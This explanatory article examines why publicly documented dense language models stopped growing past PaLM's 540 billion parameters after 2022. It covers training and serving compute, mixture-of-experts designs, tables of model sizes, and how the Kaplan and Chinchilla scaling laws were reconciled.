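# Why the largest dense language models stopped growing after 2022

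## What a parameter count measures in dense and sparse models

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The usual measure of its size is its number of parameters, the numerical values (also called weights) that it learns during training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion in 2022. Both are dense models, meaning that they use all their parameters for every piece of text they process. No developer has publicly documented a larger dense model since, and many have moved to sparse models, which store a very large number of parameters but use only a small part of them for each piece of text.

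This plateau has been observed only among models whose sizes are public. The leading companies treat the sizes of their newest systems as proprietary, as Lohn (2023) pointed out in *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As a rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of an English word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI study of how model performance depends on size, reports a slightly lower ratio of 0.71 words per token for its web text, in which 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens.

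During training, the model reads a huge body of text and, at each token, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, one in ten gives 2.3, and a perfect prediction gives zero. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

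Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along smooth curves as developers increase parameters, data and compute together. With ample data, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. This small reduction held consistently over several orders of magnitude, so a developer could train a series of small models and forecast how a much bigger one would perform before paying to train it.

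### The arithmetic of training and serving

A model's parameters are stored in matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. It uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so running a token through N parameters takes about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP).

Training costs three times as much per token, because the procedure also has to work out how the loss would change if each weight changed. This backward pass computes two derivatives for every matrix: one with respect to its weights, which gives the correction to them, and one with respect to its inputs, which the preceding layers need for their own corrections. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a technical guide by engineers then at Google DeepMind, shows that each derivative takes as many operations as the forward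 pass did. The total is 2N + 2N + 2N = 6N FLOP per token, and over D training tokens the training compute C is

**C ≈ 6ND**

EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the same formula with the same split, a third of the compute going forward and two thirds backward.

GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³ in its table of model details. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, calculated in its blog post *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* that a single Nvidia V100 running at its theoretical peak would need 355 years to do that much computation.

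The formula also fits two DeepMind models in the same table. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 325 billion tokens, for 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, for 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher is four times the size of Chinchilla, but the two runs used almost the same compute, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute.

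Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. It needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token of input or output, or 350 billion FLOP for GPT-3. A 1,500-token question with a 500-token answer therefore takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Since training takes about 6ND FLOP, a model of any size uses as much compute in serving as it did in training once it has processed 3D tokens, three times as many as it trained on. For GPT-3 that is 900 billion tokens.

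Both formulas are approximations. They leave out the work of comparing each token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model calculates that in training this extra work matches everything else only when the text is eight times the model's internal width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token), or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. 6ND also counts only the main pass over the training text, and many developers now add a good deal of further training afterwards, including reinforcement learning.

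### How dense and mixture-of-experts layers process a token

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. In each layer, attention updates a token's list of numbers using information from the tokens before it. A feed-forward block, often called an MLP, then processes each token's list separately. It expands the list to about four times its width, applies a simple non-linear function and compresses it back to its original width. How To Scale Your Model describes a typical layout in which the feed-forward blocks hold three quarters of the parameters and attention holds the rest. A model with 64 such layers and a width of 4,096 has roughly 16 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them in feed-forward blocks.

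In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters, so N in the formulas is the total parameter count.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model keeps the attention part of each layer and replaces the single feed-forward block with many, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and picks the few with the highest scores, typically two according to the guide. Only those experts process the token, and the layer sums their outputs. The next layer repeats the process with its own router and experts.

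Suppose a developer replaces each feed-forward block in the 16-billion-parameter model above with eight experts of the same size, and each token uses two experts per layer. The model now stores 4 + 8 × 12 = 100 billion parameters, called its total parameters, and each token passes through 4 + 2 × 12 = 28 billion, called its active parameters. In a dense model the two counts are equal.

MoE models route each token separately at each MoE layer, so neighbouring words in a sentence can go through different experts. The experts are not complete models, since they all depend on the same attention layers. Popular descriptions often get this wrong. Lohn, for instance, describes MoE models as several smaller specialised models stitched together, with each query going to the most suitable one. Routing saves arithmetic, but when the experts sit on different chips, the system has to send tokens to the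 right chip and back in every MoE layer, which is traffic that a dense model does not have.

Real models can have far more than eight experts. Kimi (2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 896 experts, of which 16 are active. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* puts the model's active parameters at 104 billion, or 3.7% of the total. This is higher than the 1.8% of experts that are active because every token also uses other parts of the model, such as attention. If the experts are all the same size, these figures imply that about 55 billion parameters are always in use and the 16 active experts contribute about 49 billion more.

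### What total and active parameters each govern

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is its total number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. In a sparse model, that total includes every expert, because the router may choose any of them for the next token, so the server has to keep them all in memory. At four bytes per parameter (32-bit numbers), GPT-3 takes up 700 GB, which Lambda compared with the 48 GB on the largest single GPU of the time. Storing each weight less precisely reduces GPT-3 to 350 GB at two bytes per parameter and 175 GB at one byte. Kimi K3 stores its weights in a four-bit format, about half a byte each, so its 2.8 trillion parameters need roughly 1.4 TB.

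The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic a model does per token, so it is the N in 2N and 6ND. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention when it estimates the training compute of other developers' models. One is Trinity Large, an MoE model with 400 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes another MoE model, with 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The table applies the formulas to both models and to GPT-3.

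| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Storage at 2 bytes each | FLOP per token served (2N) | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 350 GB | 350 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 800 GB | 26 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2,000 GB | 64 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

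Kimi K2 needs nearly six times as much storage as GPT-3 but less than a fifth of the arithmetic per token. Its training still took over nine times as much compute because it used about 50 times as many tokens. Using the headline figure of 1 trillion parameters in 6ND gives 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 31 times too high. Comparing Kimi K2's 1 trillion parameters directly with PaLM's 540 billion is the same kind of mistake.

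### Rising compute and the plateau

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, and the trend among the five largest models amounts to about a 10,000-fold increase in total. Developers achieved this growth by using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones.

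Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year for growth in training compute, and names xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a little over five years after GPT-3, and used about 1,600 times as much compute. Compute therefore grew slightly more than 4× a year between the two models, at the low end of the interval.

These rates rest partly on estimates, since companies seldom publish the training compute of their largest models. A check by Epoch AI, using data up to May 2024, gives the rates some support. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming growth of 4× a year, Epoch projected 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared. It separately estimated that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

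The growth has not been steady either. Lohn saw signs of a slowdown in 2023. Epoch AI's analysis also found one but dated it to around 2018, before GPT-3, which is too early to explain any change in 2022. More recently, OpenAI departed from its pattern of using roughly 100 times more compute for each new generation. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI acknowledged that scaling had slowed and expected a return to the trend, "though perhaps not for long".

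Even with those qualifications, training compute kept rising after the largest dense models stopped growing. PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Grok 4 used about 200 times as much three years later, but no developer published a dense model larger than PaLM in those years. If a developer had used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scaled up GPT-3's parameters and training tokens by the same factor, the result would be a dense model with about 7 trillion parameters, 13 times as many as PaLM, trained on about 12 trillion tokens.

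There are four main explanations:

- The models of 2020 to 2022 were undertrained, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla, whose estimates call for 4.3 or 12 trillion training tokens (depending on the method) for a model of GPT-3's size, against the 0.3 trillion it got.
- Serving a large dense model is expensive, because the developer pays for about 2N FLOP on every token that every user sends or receives.
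- The fast memory on GPUs and other accelerators has to hold the weights and can deliver them to the processor only at a limited speed, which makes very large dense models awkward and slow to run.
- MoE models let developers go on adding total parameters with a much smaller increase in arithmetic per token, so those who wanted a bigger model no longer had to make it dense.

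## The sizes of the largest dense models, 2020 to 2026

GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier language model, according to the Epoch AI study *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022). Microsoft and Nvidia tripled that size in October 2021 with Megatron-Turing NLG, at 530 billion parameters. PaLM followed in April 2022 and was only 2% larger, so nearly all the growth from GPT-3 to PaLM came in the first seventeen months.

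The table lists the largest dense models on the public record up to 2022 and the main large ones since.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Share of PaLM's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 32% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 98% |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 52% |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 100% |
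| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 180 billion | 33% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 340 billion | 63% |
| Tele-FLM-1T | BAAI and TeleAI | July 2024 | 1,084 billion | 201% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion | 75% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | July 2024 | 123 billion | 23% |
| Command A | Cohere | March 2025 | 111 billion | 21% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral AI | April 2026 | 128 billion | 24% |

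Up to 2022, parameters and training text grew together. Dividing PaLM's training compute by six times its parameter count implies about 0.77 trillion training tokens, compared with 0.3 trillion for GPT-3. PaLM had 3.1 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and about 2.6 times as many training tokens, which together account for its eightfold increase in compute.

After PaLM, the largest dense models shrank to 180 billion parameters in 2023, grew to 405 billion in 2024 and then shrank again. Meta chose the 405 billion size as roughly compute-optimal for its training budget. The largest dense release of 2026 is probably Mistral Medium 3.5, which is smaller than GPT-3. Mistral AI describes it as "a single 128B dense model", and NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* (2026) dates its release to 29 April 2026.

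Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of model designs, suggests that even that size has become unusual for a dense model. Among its entries from January to late November 2026, the largest dense model has 33 billion parameters, and every larger model is an MoE model, with totals as high as 2.8 trillion. The catalogue is incomplete, since it omits Mistral Medium 3.5. The highest active count it lists is 104 billion, so Mistral's dense model uses more parameters per token than Kimi K3, an MoE model 22 times its size. In October, Mistral released an MoE model with 1 trillion total and 52 billion active parameters.

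### Tele-FLM-1T, a dense model larger than PaLM

Tele-FLM-1T is an exception to the plateau, and apparently the only one on record by late 2026. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and TeleAI, the AI institute of the state-owned carrier China Telecom, built it with 1,083.74 billion parameters. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *52B to 1T*, describe the design as a standard GPT-style transformer and do not use the word "dense", but one can check from the layer sizes they publish:

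- Each layer has four attention matrices of 20,480 × 20,480 and three feed-forward matrices of 20,480 × 98,304, which makes about 7.72 billion parameters.
- The model has 140 such layers, for 1,080.5 billion.
- Two further matrices, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and back again, add 3.3 billion.

The sum, 1,083.7 billion, matches the published total and leaves no parameters for extra experts, so the model is dense. The earlier *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024) also named larger dense models as the team's next goal.

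The developers did very little training at that size, though. They began with a 52-billion-parameter model and enlarged it during training, first to 102 billion and then to 1 trillion. At each enlargement they initially multiplied the contribution of the new parameters by zero, so that the bigger model computed exactly what the smaller one had, and then gradually raised the multiplier to one. New layers began as copies of neighbouring ones. Of the 2,319 billion training tokens, 2,003 billion went through the smallest version, 300 billion through the middle one and only 15.7 billion, or 0.7%, through the full model.

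By the 6ND formula, the last stage took about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's total, and all three stages together took about 9.2 × 10²³, well under half of PaLM's total. Training the full-size model on all the tokens from the start would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sixteen times the three-stage total. Li and colleagues lacked the resources for that comparison and for a comprehensive benchmark evaluation. The weights are available under an open licence through BAAI and TeleAI's model card, *Tele-FLM-1T*, which describes the model as still under evaluation.

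Tele-FLM-1T is good evidence that a team with 896 GPUs can assemble a trillion-parameter dense model and keep its training stable, but it is almost no evidence of how well such a model would perform if fully trained. PaLM remains the largest dense model on record that a developer both trained at full size throughout and evaluated properly, and the plateau is best understood as applying to models that meet both conditions.

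China Telecom may have built a second trillion-parameter dense model. Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips* covers a model that the company did not name and that is separate from Tele-FLM-1T, which ran on Nvidia chips. It is unclear whether the unnamed model is dense, so it can't be counted as dense or ruled out.

### The parameter gap

In mid-2022, before the plateau was visible, Villalobos and colleagues reported the parameter counts of 238 machine learning systems going back to the 1950s. They chose systems that were highly cited, historically important, state of the art or widely deployed. From 2020 on, many of the systems had fewer than 20 billion parameters and many had more than 70 billion, but very few fell in between, a pattern they called the parameter gap.

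To test whether the gap could be an accident, they simulated 10,000 datasets with the same dates as the real one, assuming that sizes grow exponentially with random scatter, and measured the widest gap in each. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000 for the whole dataset and 2% for language models alone. The 2% is probably the better estimate, because hardly any other kind of system was large enough to be above the gap. Some models in the gap were also left out of the dataset. Anthropic had a 52-billion-parameter model that missed the inclusion criteria, and the 62-billion version of PaLM was excluded because the dataset kept only the largest model from each paper.

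The models above the gap matter more for the plateau. Between 2018 and 2022, the systems below it doubled in size about every eight months. The 27 systems above it had no identifiable trend, and a fitted line explained none of the variation (R² = 0.00). The line for the language models among them was flat without two early MoE models, Switch and GShard, which made the group appear to be shrinking.

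This does not show that sizes had stopped growing. The interval around the slope runs from −0.4 to +0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which covers everything from shrinking by 60% a year to growing by nearly 60%. It is hard to get a narrower interval from 27 systems over about two years.

Villalobos and colleagues preferred two explanations for the gap, and were not confident in either:

- **Splitting the model across servers.** Training needs memory for much more than the weights, so a single GPU of the time could train only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and a server with 8 or 16 GPUs could manage about 20 billion. Anything larger had to be split between servers, which required a lot of engineering. Once a team had paid that fixed cost, it made sense to go well past 20 billion. However, the practitioners they corresponded with did not mention this as a major factor in their decisions.
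- **Competing with GPT-3.** A developer that wanted to beat GPT-3 at generating text needed either a model of similar size or a new idea, and everyone else had little reason to build anything so large. Most of the models above the gap were indeed notable for setting records in language generation. But an earlier tenfold jump in size, made by the word-representation system Word2Vec, left no gap behind it.

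Researchers who compared two explanations for why few models had 20 to 70 billion parameters thought the better supported one was that developers were trying to match or beat GPT-3. This also has some bearing on why the largest models stopped growing, because a developer with that aim has a reason to build a model of about 175 billion parameters and not much reason to build one of a trillion. Meta's OPT-175B and the BigScience research collective's 176-billion-parameter model were both almost exactly the size of GPT-3.

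Hardware limits do not appear to be why the largest dense models stopped growing. Villalobos and colleagues noted that 3,072 GPUs were enough to train a trillion-parameter transformer, and they expected serious trouble for dense models only beyond about 10 trillion parameters.

### Omdia's estimate of frontier growth

The research firm Omdia estimates that the parameter counts of frontier models grew more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021 but have grown by only about 5% a year since. Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* and an April 2026 article in the Cyprus Mail both report these figures, but neither specifies which models Omdia counted or whether it combined dense and MoE models.

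Omdia's figure of 5% a year is very unlikely to describe documented dense models, whose sizes have gone down. Five years of growth at that rate comes to 28%, which would take the largest dense model from Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion parameters in 2021 to about 680 billion in 2026, more than five times the size of Mistral Medium 3.5. The figure fits much better if the series includes MoE models and counts their total parameters. The largest systems in the data of Villalobos and colleagues had about 2 trillion parameters, and 28% growth would bring that to roughly 2.6 trillion, the same order of magnitude as the largest open-weight MoE models of 2026. Omdia might also have used estimates for closed models, or averaged over several models a year.

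Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell links much of the slowdown to AI agents, which get some of their performance from using tools and so replace expensive GPU work with cheaper CPU work. This could be a reason sizes have stayed flat recently, but it is a poor explanation of how the slowdown began, because Omdia dates it to 2021, years before such agents were widely used.

### When the plateau began

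The record size for dense models stopped rising in April 2022 with PaLM, or in October 2021 if PaLM's 2% increase over the previous record doesn't count. But the typical large model has shown no clear growth since 2020, because most developers who followed GPT-3 built models around its size or somewhat larger, and only a couple reached 500 billion parameters.

I would not put much weight on the difference between October 2021 and April 2022. A six-month pause between records is not unusual, and it only looks like the start of a plateau because nothing larger came in the following years. The flat trend from 2020 is more interesting. The DeepMind paper that found these models undertrained appeared in March 2022, so it can help explain why PaLM had no larger successor, but not why most developers were already staying near GPT-3's size a year earlier. At least part of the pattern needs another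 cause, such as competition with GPT-3 or the cost of training.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a later date for the end of growth. It reports that the parameter counts of notable models rose through 2022 and have stayed close to 1 trillion for the three years since. This series clearly includes MoE models, since Tele-FLM-1T is the only dense model on record near that size. Stanford HAI also thinks the flat trend probably understates real growth, because the leading laboratories stopped reporting parameter counts.

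### How much the public record can support

The table has only eleven models over six years, so single releases make a big difference. Without Llama 3.1 405B, the largest fully trained dense model after PaLM would be Nvidia's, at 340 billion parameters, and without both it would be Falcon, at 180 billion. Two companies' releases in the summer of 2024 account for most of the recovery from the 2023 low.

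A bigger problem is that the record now covers different developers. The largest dense models up to 2022 came from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, and Microsoft with Nvidia. The later ones come mostly from companies that publish their models' weights. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models. Nikolić (2026) tries to infer lower bounds on the size of such models from how well they recall famous texts, in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*.

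Some of the apparent drop after 2022 could come from the companies with the most compute no longer publishing the sizes of their models. The evidence for a plateau is reasonably strong for open-weight models, whose designs anyone can inspect. Nearly all of the largest open-weight releases of 2026 are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models.

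## Chinchilla and the shift from parameters to data, 2020 to 2023

A developer planning a training run usually knows its compute budget in advance, from the number of chips it has and how long it can use them. Since C ≈ 6ND, the budget fixes the product of parameters and training tokens, so doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the model can be trained on. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published an estimate of this split that favoured very large models. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers published one that called for much smaller models and far more text. The largest dense models stopped growing at almost the same time.

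### Kaplan's case for putting compute into size

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens to find the size that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, C. The best size grew roughly as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. In their experiments large models learned more from each token, so stopping a large model's training early gave a lower loss than training a small one for longer, and they wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

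Developers used their compute accordingly. The five large dense models that DeepMind listed in 2022 ranged from 137 billion to 530 billion parameters, but none had trained on more than 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest, trained on 10% fewer tokens than GPT-3. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, say Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

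But no one followed the law exactly. It puts the best size at 1.3 billion parameters times C^0.73, with C in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This gives 310 to 520 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute, depending on the batch size (how much text the model reads between updates to its weights), and 1.4 to 2.3 trillion for PaLM's. GPT-3 and PaLM were much smaller than that. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that researchers tend to train smaller models for longer than is optimal because of hardware constraints. They also expected their equations to break down at or before about 1 trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. PaLM used about three times that much compute, so by 2022 training had reached a scale at which Kaplan and colleagues doubted the law would hold.

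### DeepMind's three estimates

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data.

For the training-curve method, the team trained models of several fixed sizes four times each, for lengths that varied by a factor of 16. They plotted loss against compute for every run, found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and fitted a curve to the sizes of those models. The best size grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

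The fixed-budget method used nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each one, the team trained models of many sizes, giving each model as many tokens as the budget allowed. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, which the team estimated by fitting a parabola to the losses. This best size grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

The loss-formula method fitted one equation to all the final losses:

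**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The A term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the B term is the penalty for having too few training tokens. Substituting D = C/6N and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

**αA/N^α = βB/D^β**

For a given amount of compute C, the loss is lowest when 1% more parameters would reduce it by as much as 1% more tokens, since both take the same extra compute. The best parameter count N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If the loss penalties for limited parameters and limited data shrink at the same rate (α = β), the exponent is one half, and parameters and tokens should grow in proportion. DeepMind's fit gave an exponent of 0.46.

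All three estimates are close to 0.5, which means a developer with four times the compute should double both the parameters and the tokens. The fixed-budget method gave 0.50 on a second collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code. Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two laws at 10²¹ FLOP, where Kaplan's law gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters and theirs gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

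### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model size for Gopher's training compute was 40 to 70 billion parameters. They chose the top of that range for Chinchilla and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for Gopher.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a selection of their tests. It leaves out scores that they did not report or that came from a different prompt format.

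| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | – |
| BIG-bench: 62 varied tasks | 65.1 | 54.4 | – | – |
| RACE-h: reading comprehension | 82.3 | 71.6 | – | – |
| Natural Questions: factual recall, 64 examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | – |
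| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| Winogrande: common sense | 74.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| HellaSwag: common sense | 80.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| PIQA: common sense | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four. Its lead over Gopher was large on exam questions, reading and factual recall, and small or absent on common sense. Megatron-Turing NLG had nearly eight times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used almost 50% more compute by the 6ND formula. In the table, it beats Chinchilla only on PIQA, by 0.2 points.

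Chinchilla was also cheaper to run than Gopher because it needed about 140 billion FLOP per token served, compared with 560 billion, and a quarter of the memory.

The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher has some weaknesses. They were the only two comparable runs at that scale, and they differed in more than size and tokens. Chinchilla used a newer optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), which lowered the loss in DeepMind's own experiments, and a slightly different mix of text. Some of its lead probably comes from these changes. It was also trained on over four times as much text, which was more likely to include passages from the benchmarks, and Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the benchmarks where this was a concern. Still, Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU with a quarter of the parameters, which is hard to explain if Kaplan's law was right, since that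 law implies Gopher was too small for its budget.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually raise it from near zero at the start of a run and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, lowering the rate over about 130 billion tokens, and measured losses partway through. A run stopped at 10 billion tokens on that schedule still has a high learning rate, so its loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. Their method therefore understated what a model can learn from a short run.

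Two groups tested this explanation in 2024, and both found that it accounts for little of the gap. Porian and colleagues trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters in more than 900 runs. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then changed one thing at a time. The table shows how the exponent changed on one of their two datasets, and the results on the other were similar.

| Set-up | Best size grows as |
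|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | C^0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the final layer | C^0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | C^0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | C^0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size instead, with a constant learning rate | C^0.50 |

The starting point is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by estimating what smaller batches would have achieved.

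The biggest correction is to count the compute used by the final layer, which turns the model's list of numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out. This hardly matters in a large model, but in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained, the final layer accounts for about 90% of the compute. Small models therefore seemed to use much less compute than they did, which distorted the trend across sizes. The long warmup distorted it too, because small models were still warming up when they should have been finishing. They needed extra tokens as a result, so the number of tokens seemed to grow very slowly with compute.

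Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached the same main conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had left the matrices that depend on vocabulary size out of their parameter count, and in a model with about 10 million other parameters those matrices are as big as everything else. Pearce and Song took DeepMind's loss formula, removed those matrices from the count and simulated models across Kaplan's range of sizes. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, of up to 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 counting every parameter and 0.74 without those matrices. When they tuned the learning rate, the exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 across different schedules.

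Both groups worked with models far smaller than the largest dense models and measured training loss, which is only a rough guide to how useful a model is. But the errors they found in Kaplan's method all shrink as models grow, which explains why a law that fitted small models well was misleading for large ones.

### Correcting the Chinchilla fit

DeepMind's own results were also inconsistent. The training-curve and fixed-budget methods implied about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, but the loss formula implied about 70, which would mean Chinchilla was too big.

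Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the problem to the fitting procedure. They recovered 240 data points from the colours of a chart in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula, which gave an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The DeepMind team had averaged its errors instead of summing them, which made its fitting software stop before it reached the best answer, as members of the team confirmed. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the penalty for too few tokens by about 13% at typical dataset sizes.

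The early stop also made the DeepMind estimate look far too precise. Its published range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had done a few hundred. The corrected fit is much less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the data are consistent with an optimum anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

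Researchers are still revising these methods. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the parabolas fitted in the fixed-budget method. The exponent of one half probably does not depend on these biases, since Porian and colleagues got 0.50 by interpolating between data points instead of fitting parabolas. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines parts of both laws, and on one large set of runs its errors within the fitted range are about half those of the Chinchilla formula.

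### Compute-optimal sizes from GPT-3 to 2025

The rule of thumb that came out of this work is D = 20N. Putting it into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², and so

**N = √(C/120)**

Porian and colleagues put Chinchilla's compute at 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP. For that amount, the formula gives 70 billion parameters, which is the model's actual size. The table applies the formula to larger and smaller runs.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Comparable run | Compute-optimal parameters | Training tokens needed | Actual parameters |
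|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 2020 | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 175 billion |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM, 2022 | 144 billion | 2.9 trillion | 540 billion |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, 2023 (estimate) | 408 billion | 8.2 trillion | undisclosed |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 563 billion | 11 trillion | 405 billion |
| 4.6 × 10²⁶ | just below Grok 4, 2025 (estimate) | 2.0 trillion | 39 trillion | undisclosed |

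GPT-3 and PaLM were each more than three times the optimal size for their training compute. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is uncertain, but even at 4 tokens per parameter, the end of the range that most favours large models, PaLM's compute would justify only about 320 billion parameters.

The cost of this mistake was moderate, at least in training. The formula as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues is

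**L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366**

The fitted scaling formula predicts a loss of 1.951 for PaLM's size and token count, and 1.938 for a 144-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute. The gap is small because 1.817 of each loss is irreducible. The rest is about 9% lower for the smaller model. A compute-optimal model would have matched PaLM's predicted loss with a little under 60% of PaLM's compute, and Gopher's with about half of Gopher's. These figures are rough because the formula was fitted to models of at most 16 billion parameters. They suggest that saving compute in training mattered less than saving it in use, since a 144-billion-parameter model needs only 27% of PaLM's arithmetic per token.

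### When the law stops favouring smaller models

Chinchilla's scaling law predicts a one-time drop in the size of the largest models, as developers start training on more tokens per parameter, followed by renewed growth in which parameters double each time compute quadruples. A model with PaLM's 540 billion parameters is compute-optimal at about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so by this law a developer with more compute than that should train a larger model.

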